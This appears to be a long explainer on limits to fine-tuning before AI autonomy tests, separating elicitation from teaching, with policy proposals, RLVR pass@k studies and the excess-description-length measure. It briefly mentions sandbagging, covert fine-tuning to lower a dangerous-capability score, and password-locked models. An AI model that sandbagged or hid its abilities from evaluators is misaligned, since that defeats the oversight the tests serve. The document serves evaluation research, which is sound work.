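# Limits on fine-tuning before an AI capability test: separating elicitation from teaching

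## Why a test might allow fine-tuning, and why it might limit it

A cap on pre-test fine-tuning limits how much extra training a tester may give an AI model before measuring what the model can do. The need for a cap comes up in proposals to restrict AI systems that can act on their own. Those proposals depend on an autonomy test, which measures whether a model can carry out long tasks without a person steering it, and the test's designer has to decide what state the model should be in when the test begins. Many models have abilities that don't appear until someone trains the model a little further. Bringing out such an ability is called elicitation. Further training can also give a model an ability it never had, which is called teaching, and a tester can't tell from the score alone which of the two happened.

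No enacted law appears to contain an autonomy test with this kind of cap. The closest match is a clause with a 1% figure in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a company's commitment about its own models. The cap is still a design idea, and most of the numbers that could be used to set it come from rules with other purposes.

### Proposals that need an autonomy test

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out one of the fuller proposals. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to block AI that combines autonomy, generality (a wide scope of tasks) and intelligence (expert-level competence). He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of those properties and stays under human control.

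A finding of autonomy has large consequences under this scheme. If a model is strong only in generality and intelligence, its developer must register it before training and, before deployment, win approval for a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. If the model is also strongly autonomous, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the safety case must cover, among other things, a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. The developer would also face strict liability, meaning it pays for harm even if it was not careless. One way for the developer to avoid these consequences is to show that the system is "passive".

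Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks" without significant human oversight. A system counts as passive only if this ability stays very limited "even under modest modification". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month earlier, uses nearly the same tiers but defines strong autonomy only by what the system is able to do. Under that definition, a tester could test the model as the developer supplies it. Under Aguirre's, the tester has to try to make the model autonomous, and somebody has to decide how much effort still counts as "easily", since Aguirre gives no figure. He also concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous, so the models whose classification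 matters most are probably the ones closest to the threshold.

A US bill from September 2026 uses similar wording. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities across a broad range of tasks. The trigger is general ability and not autonomy as such, but a regulator would have the same difficulty with "easily". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

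In Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, comes closer to an autonomy test. It lists four "precursor skills", among them breaking into computer networks and acquiring money. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal or amounts to following the system's directions. The draft leaves evaluation methods and thresholds to later regulations.

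The draft bill also creates a legal risk for testers. It makes facilitating superintelligence an offence, which includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, defined as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. A defendant cannot argue that the work was secondary to other research. A tester who fine-tunes a model on hacking tasks would therefore want an exemption, or a good argument that elicitation only reveals capacity without adding to it. The question may never reach a court, because Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support the bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

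### What fine-tuning is and how to count it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts these weights. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, uses a broad body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model.

In fine-tuning by imitation, the trainer collects worked examples of the wanted behaviour, such as records of people repairing a broken server, and adjusts the weights until the model gives such text a high probability. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Imitation can introduce new methods, because the examples may contain things the model has never produced. Reinforcement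 learning requires the model to succeed at least partly on some attempts, though a long training run can build considerable ability from a few such successes.

Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. In the common "low-rank" design, the trainer learns a correction to a block of weights, formed by multiplying two thinner blocks. For a square block with 8,192 rows and columns, or about 67 million numbers, the thinner blocks might be 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original.

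The usual estimate of what training costs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute in FLOP, each FLOP being one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The 6 has a simple origin. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Passing the error signal back through the layers takes another 2, and working out the change to each weight takes 2 more.

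For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion pretraining tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning all its weights on a thousand records of 10,000 tokens each takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth as much.

The estimate fits imitation best. Training 0.4% of the weights with an adapter still takes about two-thirds of the compute needed to train them all, because the error signal has to pass through the frozen weights and only the last 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token mostly drop out. In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate its attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A run that discards more than two-thirds of its attempts uses more compute to generate them than to learn from the rest, so a limit in FLOP has to specify whether generation counts.

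### Why the untouched model is a poor object for the test

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given an instruction, it may produce more instructions of the same kind, so its failure at a long task is weak evidence about its skills. Developers train commercial models to follow instructions but also to refuse some, so a low score on hacking tasks may reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. In both cases, a small amount of further training could change the result.

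METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, included fine-tuning in an example protocol in March 2024. Testers first use practice tasks to repeatedly fine-tune the model, rewrite its prompts and improve its scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools and works in steps. Then they run the model on separate test tasks. By METR's basic criterion, the testers have done enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks."

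A test might allow fine-tuning because other people may fine-tune the model later. METR's scenarios include a person who steals the weights and fine-tunes the model for harmful work, and a developer who plans to publish the weights has to consider how others will train the model further. In either case, a low score from the model without fine-tuning gives little reassurance.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee from around 2025, criticizes companies for mostly not testing versions specially trained in a dangerous task. The author found that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and that there was limited public evidence it had run them. A commenter whose team had started on such tests in 2022 recalled warning that the whole testing effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important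 part of it, presumably because a reassuring result would then mean little.

In an early 2025 call for research, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treated it as an open question whether imitation training, a form of fine-tuning, reliably corrects under-elicitation (a test result below what the model could do with modest further effort) or sandbagging (a model holding back on a test). It also asked how easily somebody could fine-tune a model to lower its score on a dangerous-capability test without detection. So it matters who does the fine-tuning, as well as how much they do.

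### Why unlimited fine-tuning is no better

An autonomy test includes a way of scoring success, which is most of what training needs. Aguirre observes that if people can cleanly define a goal or a measure of success, an AI system can in most cases learn to achieve it. He is not discussing tests, but the same reasoning applies to them. A tester with thousands of practice tasks, an automatic scorer and no budget limit is in the same position as a company building an agent. Most general-purpose models of reasonable size would probably pass after enough training. A very small model might not, and a protein-folding network would have almost nothing to start from, but a regulator hardly needs a test to classify those. The test would classify nearly all of the harder cases as autonomous.

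Aguirre expects that, under a ceiling on total compute, developers might spend half the budget on pretraining a general model and half on training it to very high ability in a narrower range of tasks. Fine-tuning on that scale would go well beyond eliciting what the model could already do.

METR separates practice tasks from test tasks, which keeps testers from training the model on the answers. A high score therefore has to reflect something that carries over to new tasks. But that could still be a general skill that testers taught the model, such as recovering from a failed command.

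### Two errors, and who pays for them

A tester who does too little fine-tuning misses an ability the model has. The developer then sells the model, or publishes its weights, under the light rules for tools. A user or a thief can later supply the missing training and harm people who had no part in the test. If the weights are public, nobody can take them back. The developer may even benefit, since a lenient result spares it a heavier safety case, and that is a reason not to let developers alone decide how much fine-tuning to do.

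A tester who fine-tunes a model too much reports an ability that the fine-tuning taught it. The developer then faces stricter approval and liability or, under a ban, loses the product, and customers lose a tool that was no more autonomous than similar products. If every capable model ends up in the autonomous tier, developers gain nothing by building non-autonomous ones, and the regulation loses the incentive behind Aguirre's safe harbours. The tester also has to guard or delete a more dangerous copy of the model.

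One could argue that teaching a model during a test is not an error. If a tester can make a model autonomous for a few thousand dollars, so can someone who steals it, and it hardly matters to anyone harmed whether the model had the ability beforehand. On this view, only the price matters. Aguirre's word "easily" seems to fit this view, since it covers a model that someone could cheaply teach as well as one that already has the ability. The argument is persuasive for models whose weights are public or poorly guarded, but less so for a model that never leaves its developer's servers. It also doesn't justify unlimited fine-tuning, because a change that is expensive enough is no longer easy. A cap on fine-tuning could therefore be meant either to keep the tester from teaching the model or to approximate the effort a realistic outsider would make, and the right cap for one purpose may be wrong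 for the other. METR accounts for outsiders partly by adjusting the measured score for later elicitation, using its own rough estimates of the gains.

### Other limits that resemble this one

A cap on fine-tuning before a test applies only to the tester, for that test, and exceeding it invalidates the result. General ceilings on training are meant to prevent dangerous models, so they prohibit anyone from training beyond them. The draft treaty against superintelligence described in the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training above 10²⁴. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and counts fine-tuning, including the preparation of its data, towards the total.

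The numbers in MIRI's draft do not carry over to a capability test, because 10²³ FLOP is enough to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model above on about 240 billion tokens, which could teach it a great deal. The draft would not have allowed that model's pretraining in the first place.

A rule can also limit what happens during the test separately from fine-tuning. A tester can give the model a web browser or a command line, and more or less time to work, and each choice can change the score without changing the model's weights. Open Philanthropy groups such aids with fine-tuning as "post-training enhancements". METR, for instance, asks for a compute budget during each test task worth at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need. This minimum applies to the test run, not to the earlier fine-tuning. A regulator could combine a minimum like this with a tight cap on fine-tuning,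 and testers would then probably put more of their effort into prompts and scaffolding.

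## What separates eliciting an ability from teaching one

Some cases are easy. If a model was pretrained on millions of pages about programming and writes good code once a little training makes it follow instructions, the training elicited the ability. Training that gets a model to use the commands of a software tool released after its pretraining ended has taught it something. Most of what a tester does before an autonomy test falls between these cases, and whether it counts as eliciting or teaching depends on the definition. People use at least three definitions, which don't always give the same answer.

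### Effort, probability and mechanism

Under one definition, a model has an ability if a small amount of work brings it out, measured in dollars, training examples, FLOP or an engineer's hours. Aguirre's definition, which uses the word "easily", is of this type. This approach suits a regulator worried about outsiders, but it has odd results. If fifty examples are enough to teach a model something absent from its earlier training, the model counts as having already had the ability. And when someone invents a more efficient training method, existing models gain abilities by this definition even though their weights haven't changed.

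Under another definition, fine-tuning elicits an ability if it raises the probability of behaviours the model could already produce, and teaches one if it enables new behaviours. Much of the experimental work relies on this definition, probably because researchers can check for a behaviour by running the original model many times.

Under the definition by mechanism, fine-tuning elicits an ability if it reuses circuits already in the network (groups of weights that together do some job, such as carrying a digit) and teaches one if it builds new circuits. This is perhaps closest to what people mean by "having" an ability, but it is the hardest definition to apply. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, testing it on school mathematics. They planted reasoning mistakes in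 problems and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to detect them. The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that training made the model give its best reasoning first but did not change the reasoning itself.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives contrary evidence. It traces 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end, alongside other features that training only amplified. The two results may both be right, because a probe for mistakes would not detect a new circuit that does something else, and a feature that starts near zero may have existed too faintly to measure. A regulator can't do much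 with this definition until researchers have something like a full inventory of a model's circuits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) takes a different approach to the same distinction, using excess description length to count the bits of generalisable information that a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data.

### Reweighting what the model already does

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, work out the probability definition in some detail. "Capability creation" is their term for teaching. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model answers prompt x with response y, and q(y|x) the same probability after fine-tuning. Many reinforcement learning methods for language models look for the q that maximises

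average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets how heavily training penalises the move. The best q has a simple form:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here R is the reward and Z rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists use the same formula for a system that balances low energy against disorder, which is why Li and Liu use the term "free energy". High reward corresponds to low energy. This kind of training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response whose probability started at exactly zero would stay at zero however large its reward.

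For two competing responses a and b, the formula gives

ln[q(a)/q(b)] = ln[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Suppose a right answer starts out a million times less likely than a common wrong one. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The logarithm of one millionth is about −13.8, so the right answer overtakes the wrong one once 1/β exceeds 13.8. After training, the right answer is about 45 times less likely than the wrong one if β is 0.1, but about 485 times more likely if β is 0.05. A modest change in one training setting can therefore turn near-total failure into near-total success, so a sudden jump in a test score doesn't prove that the model learned anything new.

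Imitation fits the same scheme. From the distribution of the worked examples, p_demo, Li and Liu derive the energy that would make p_demo the best q, which is −β × ln(p_demo/p₀). They acknowledge that real fine-tuning doesn't compute this energy. The expression is undefined when the examples contain something to which the original model gives zero probability, and Li and Liu treat this as the boundary between elicitation and teaching.

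Fine-tuning never makes a strictly impossible text possible, because the last step of a language model already gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some positive probability. Li and Liu therefore replace strict possibility with *accessible support*, the set of behaviours a model can in practice produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Fine-tuning elicits if it reweights behaviours inside this set and teaches if it enlarges the set. They concede that accessible support has no single correct measure and that it varies with the original model, the sampling method, the scoring and the budget. The formula explains how reweighting works, but whether fine-tuning counts as eliciting or teaching depends on the budget chosen.

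*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) draws the distinction in a way that a tester could apply. A question is accessible to a model if the total probability of all correct responses exceeds a threshold ε. The definition uses the total because any single wording of a correct answer is very unlikely.

Li and Liu call it elicitation when training stabilises something the model already does often, or makes a behaviour common that had appeared only under heavy sampling. They call it discovery when success depends on several unlikely intermediate steps in a row, as in long reasoning or work with many tools. Ordinary sampling rarely completes such a sequence, and rewarding the final answer doesn't help if no attempt reaches one. The trainer has to change how the model generates attempts, for example by keeping promising partial solutions, rewarding useful steps or giving the model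 tools.

On this account, the training method alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches one. Imitation training elicits an ability when the examples show a style or format the model can already produce, but it may teach one when the examples come from a stronger model or a long search. Reinforcement learning with a strict penalty for moving away from the original model mostly changes how likely the model is to produce outputs it could already produce. It can do more when the trainer combines it with search or feedback from a real environment.

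In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family arithmetic puzzles with scrambled number names, so that it couldn't rely on ordinary school mathematics. Some puzzles suit working forwards from the start and others suit working backwards from the result. The model first learned both methods by imitating examples, mixed at random. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles then raised its accuracy on them from 47% to 96%, mainly because the model learned when to use each method. A model that had seen only backward solutions stayed at about 12% on the puzzles that suit forward working. In this small experiment, imitation supplied the methods and reinforcement learning mostly selected between them and made them more reliable, which are the less expected roles for the two kinds of training.

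### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Researchers disagree about how far this holds outside such small set-ups. The dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer, for instance against a maths problem's known solution. First-attempt scores often rise sharply after such training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the trained models solve any problems that the originals could not. They used pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy, and when k is in the hundreds, it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

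One study compared original and trained versions of open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models generally solved more problems than the originals when given few attempts at each, and fewer when given many. In one run on competition mathematics, training raised the share of test problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a coding benchmark, a trained model solved one problem that its original had missed, but missed four that the original had solved.

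An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model given a thousand attempts could guess it by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers on problems where fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 school-level problems, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems after setting aside one unclear case. The original model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, outperformed the model it was trained from at every k, and they conclude that this kind of training does add ability.

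ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, takes the other side. According to Wu and colleagues, it argues that original models keep up with their trained versions only in fields where pretraining had already made them strong, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend reasoning elsewhere. ProRL trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a long time, with measures to keep its attempts varied. The trainer also resets the reference model from time to time, so the penalty for moving away applies to a recent version instead of the original. Many small reweightings can then add up to a large change. Li and Liu's formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single fixed reference.

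Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared the released ProRL models with the original model they were trained from, allowing thousands of attempts per question on most benchmarks. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388, only the later ProRL model solved 48, only the original solved 175, and neither solved 793. On a hard graph-colouring task, the original answered 12% of questions correctly at the first attempt and ProRL 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL kept its advantage on three puzzle tasks even at the largest number of attempts compared, and 39 of the 48 questions that only it solved were outside mathematics. These results give some support to the ProRL paper's claim about weaker fields, though in those fields too the model lost more questions than it gained.

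A reply from 2026 questions the measure itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that a problem with success probability p has

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In reinforcement learning, the model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests that its chance of success per attempt is near 1/8, which makes its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of the model's answers and can push other problems out of reach. On average over two harder benchmarks, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues argue that a fall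 in overall pass@256 can hide real gains. They found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

Their best method, which puts most of its weight on such problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. It made almost no difference at 256 attempts on their other three benchmarks. An "unsolvable" problem may also be one that the model solves only rarely. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. And when all eight training attempts fail, an update can only make those wrong answers less likely, so the right answer presumably gains some of the probability they lose. Some of what looks like teaching at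 256 attempts would probably look like elicitation at 10,000.

Training raised the share of problems that Bangera and Gupta's small model solved on the first attempt from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share it solved within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training. The initial 94.5% supports that claim for most problems, but the 2.4-point gain is, if anything, evidence against it.

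The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing answers the original could already find. It doesn't support the stronger claim that such training never adds anything. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and most of the tasks end in one checkable answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that training through repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found, and a tester preparing a model for an autonomy test would probably use that kind of training.

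### Four hard cases

Learning only the answer format looks like the clearest case of elicitation. Many mathematics tests accept an answer only if the model puts it in a marked box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a match in any box in the response, the original model's scores rose on every benchmark. They concluded that part of the gain from short reinforcement learning comes from better presentation. Autonomy tests have their own formats, such as the exact syntax for calling a tool. A model that has never seen the syntax may fail every time. Under strict grading, fine-tuning then appears to have taught it the whole task. A tester can avoid this mistake by grading the original model leniently, or by putting the syntax in the prompt, before counting any of the gain as new ability.

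Eliciting is harder to separate from teaching when the ability is knowledge. Suppose a tester trains a model on a billion tokens of virology papers, perhaps 100,000 of them, and its score on a virology exam goes up. For the 70-billion-parameter model of the earlier example, this training would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of a percent of pretraining compute. The compute definition would therefore count the model as already having the knowledge, although it may have read some of the papers for the first time. The probability definition also fails if the exam is multiple choice. With four options, sixteen random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so even a model that guessed at random would count as having the knowledge. The tester would need to use open questions and check the reasons the model gives.

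Fine-tuning a model on papers before an exam may only improve its recall if the papers were already in its pretraining data. That seems to be elicitation, unless the model couldn't previously reproduce the facts in any number of attempts, in which case it hardly had the ability. The tester could train the model on papers about half of the exam's topics and test it on the rest. A gain there would have to come from something more general than the new facts, such as better use of what the model already knew. The same problem arises in an autonomy test when testers train a model on the manuals for the software it will have to operate.

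A model may also have every sub-skill a task needs and never chain them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues created this situation by training a model to imitate solutions to single arithmetic puzzles, then using reinforcement learning on chains of three to five puzzles, where each answer feeds into the next. The model improved substantially on these chains if the imitation data had included some chains of two, but otherwise didn't improve. They note that this conflicts with a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that training on single skills may not be enough, and that training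 on combined tasks also helps with the single skills.

Under the mechanism definition, such a model already has most of the parts. It lacks the ability to chain them under the probability definition, but probably has that ability under the effort definition if a few short chains among the examples are enough to get reinforcement learning started.

In an autonomy test, the number of steps in a task also matters. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", in which the chance of success shrinks exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, but at 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time. A tester who scores only whole tasks would see a new ability, because no practical number of attempts would have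 shown it before, while one who scores each step would see a model getting somewhat more reliable at things it already did. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true numbers are less extreme, but the two scoring methods still differ most on long tasks, which are what an autonomy test measures.

The remaining case is a behaviour that appears once in a million samples. By Li and Liu's formula, reinforcement learning could make it the usual response, but in practice the behaviour has to turn up during training first. Chen and colleagues' main runs made about 1.2 million attempts in total, spread over roughly 7,500 problems, so at these odds a run of that size would produce about one success on average. A tester who draws 8,192 samples from the original model has less than a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. Yet someone who knows what it looks like could write a few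 dozen examples, fine-tune the model on them, and perhaps make the behaviour common in an afternoon.

A success rate of one in a million doesn't show whether a model has an ability, because a model guessing a six-digit code it has never seen would succeed just as often. Researchers can be sure a model has an ability mainly when they have hidden it themselves, as in password-locked models, which show an ability only when given a password. Whether one in a million counts as "within reach" also depends on how many failures are tolerable. Someone with a program that checks answers automatically can tolerate a great many, but someone breaking into a monitored bank server may be able to tolerate only one or two.

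### A difference of degree

These cases suggest that the difference between eliciting and teaching is mostly one of degree. Effort comes in degrees, and so does probability, because no text has a probability of exactly zero and accessible support grows with the budget. Mechanism is the best candidate for a difference in kind, since a circuit might be absent before training and present afterwards. But the 13 features described above rose gradually from near zero, and nobody has shown at what point on such a curve an ability begins. The cases at either extreme are still clear. No realistic amount of sampling will recover a 20-digit code that the model has never seen, and a model that only needs to learn to box its answers can already do the mathematics.

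A cap on pre-test fine-tuning would therefore draw the line by convention, as laws often do with speed limits and the age of majority. This makes the proposal less appealing, because a regulator could no longer say that the test shows whether a model *is* autonomous, only that the model passes after a stated amount and kind of training. If a model passed only with the last few permitted examples, its developer could fairly complain that a slightly lower cap would have spared it the heavier rules, and the regulator could not answer by pointing to a fact about the model.

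More fine-tuning doesn't reliably mean more teaching. ProRL's long run mostly made the model reliable on questions it could already answer, while a much smaller set of transcripts from a stronger model might teach it methods it had never used. A cap on the amount of fine-tuning alone could therefore forbid the long run and allow the transcripts. To separate elicitation from teaching even roughly, the rule would also have to specify where the training examples come from, which version of the model counts as the original, and whether testers score whole tasks or individual steps.

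Testers could also run the original model many times and count a fine-tuned model's success as elicited only if the original had completed the task at least once. This works tolerably for short problems that can be checked automatically. But a long autonomous task might cost $20 an attempt, so a thousand attempts would cost $20,000. If all of them failed, the tester could conclude only that the original model's success rate was probably below about 0.3%.

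## Measuring how much a model learns during fine-tuning

Using the fine-tuning run itself as evidence of teaching takes less compute than having the original model make thousands of attempts. A model that already has an ability tends to improve after a handful of examples, while one that lacks it improves slowly because it has to learn the ability from them. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Elizabeth Donoway of the University of California, Berkeley, and three co-authors at Anthropic turn this idea into a measure called excess description length (EDL), expressed in bits. If EDL works, a regulator could in principle limit how much a tester teaches the model without limiting the tester's effort.

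### From prediction errors to bits

Take n training examples, each made of a question and the wanted answer, or label. Just before training on an example, the model gives the wanted answer some probability p. Its loss on that example is

loss = −log₂ p

An answer with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit, an answer with probability 1/4 as 2 bits, and an answer the model was certain of as 0 bits. In information theory, this number is also the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the model's predictions, and the model gave the right answer probability p. The sender needs about −log₂ p bits to tell the receiver which answer is right, so better predictions make the message shorter.

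EDL applies this to a whole training run. Alice and Bob hold identical copies of the original model and have agreed on every detail of the training. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on that example, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for every example. The higher the probability the model assigns to an answer, the fewer bits Alice has to send. At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice without having been sent any of its weights.

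The total length of her messages is ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it. Part of that total says nothing about what the model learned, because even the finished model can't predict every answer. Let L be its average loss on new examples from the same source. Subtracting L once for each example leaves

EDL = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

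Each example adds to EDL the model's loss at that moment minus the finished model's loss. On a graph of loss against examples, EDL is the area between the curve and its final level. If Alice and Bob go through the same examples again, Alice has nothing more to send, so later passes change EDL only by changing L.

A hypothetical example shows how EDL differs from a comparison of test scores. Two models each train on 1,000 examples, starting at a loss of 2.0 bits per example and ending at 0.5. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after a single example, so only that example adds to its EDL, which is 1.5 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly over the 1,000 examples and averages 0.75 bits above its final value, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The second model absorbed 500 times as much information, but tests before and after training would give identical results for the two models.

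### What raises the count

The paper works through several simplified learners, four of which matter for a cap. In the simplest, the answer to each four-option question is picked at random, so the best possible prediction gives every option a probability of 1/4, with a loss of 2 bits per question both before and after training. The model may memorise the training answers, but that doesn't help with new questions, so EDL is zero on average however long the training goes on. All that training would count towards a limit in FLOP but not towards one in bits.

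Data with no information about the right answers can still raise a test score. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared ways of getting answers from models that had only been pretrained. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correct examples. This result comes from prompting, but randomly labeled examples presumably show a model what kind of answer to give, and fine-tuning on them might do the same.

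In another simplified case, one example settles which rule applies. The intended response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a model that could give any of these needs only one example to pick the right rule. With eight equally likely rules that each predict a different answer, encoding the example's answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the model then gets every later question right. The paper also claims that one label can settle more uncertainty about the rule than it adds to EDL. This doesn't follow from its formal conditions. If equally many rules predict each label and only one rule fits the observed label, there are exactly as many rules as labels, so the two quantities are equal. But the model only has to learn the rule once to use it on every later question, which is enough to explain how a few bits can bring out a broad ability.

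Teaching looks different when a task has many separate parts. Suppose a software tool has 1,000 commands, each training example shows one command at random, and knowing a command lowers the loss on questions about it by 5 bits. For K commands and a saving of Δ bits, the paper's approximation is

EDL ≈ K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

For this tool, runs of different lengths would give:

| Training examples | Commands seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
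|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 23 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1,321 | 1.32 |
| 1,790 | 83% | 2,671 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 4,998 | 0.50 |

EDL per example first rises, because each new command makes the finished model better at predicting the whole set, and then falls as examples repeat what the model has seen. In elicitation, it falls from the start. The total in the first row is only 23 bits because the model has learned just a tenth of the commands, so anyone setting a cap could mistake it for elicitation. A low EDL is evidence of elicitation only if the score has also risen a lot.

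The last case concerns format. A model that has to begin each answer with "The answer is" learns the phrase quickly, which adds bits early in training that have nothing to do with the ability. The paper recommends counting only the tokens that carry the answer, or establishing the format beforehand with clear instructions or examples in the prompt. Isolating the answer tokens is easy with a multiple-choice exam, but in a record of an agent repairing a server, the answer is spread over hundreds of commands, with no obvious way to separate it from the author's habits of layout and phrasing. The bit counts are also much larger. If fine-tuning on a thousand such records of 10,000 tokens each lowers the loss evenly from 0.5 to 0.4 bits per token, EDL is about 500,000 bits, and some of that would be style. A cap calibrated on short exam answers wouldn't carry over to an autonomy test.

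### Experiments on real models

The paper previews results from an unnamed companion paper, apparently *Bits That Count*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, whose name suggests that it was trained on simple children's stories and had little chance to learn arithmetic. Both predicted patterns appeared on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as predicted for random labels.

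In their most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill needed for the target task, in one case multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured fine-tuning on the task itself. Fine-tuning now showed the elicitation pattern and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is much better evidence than comparing different models, which differ in many ways at once, because the researchers had added the knowledge themselves.

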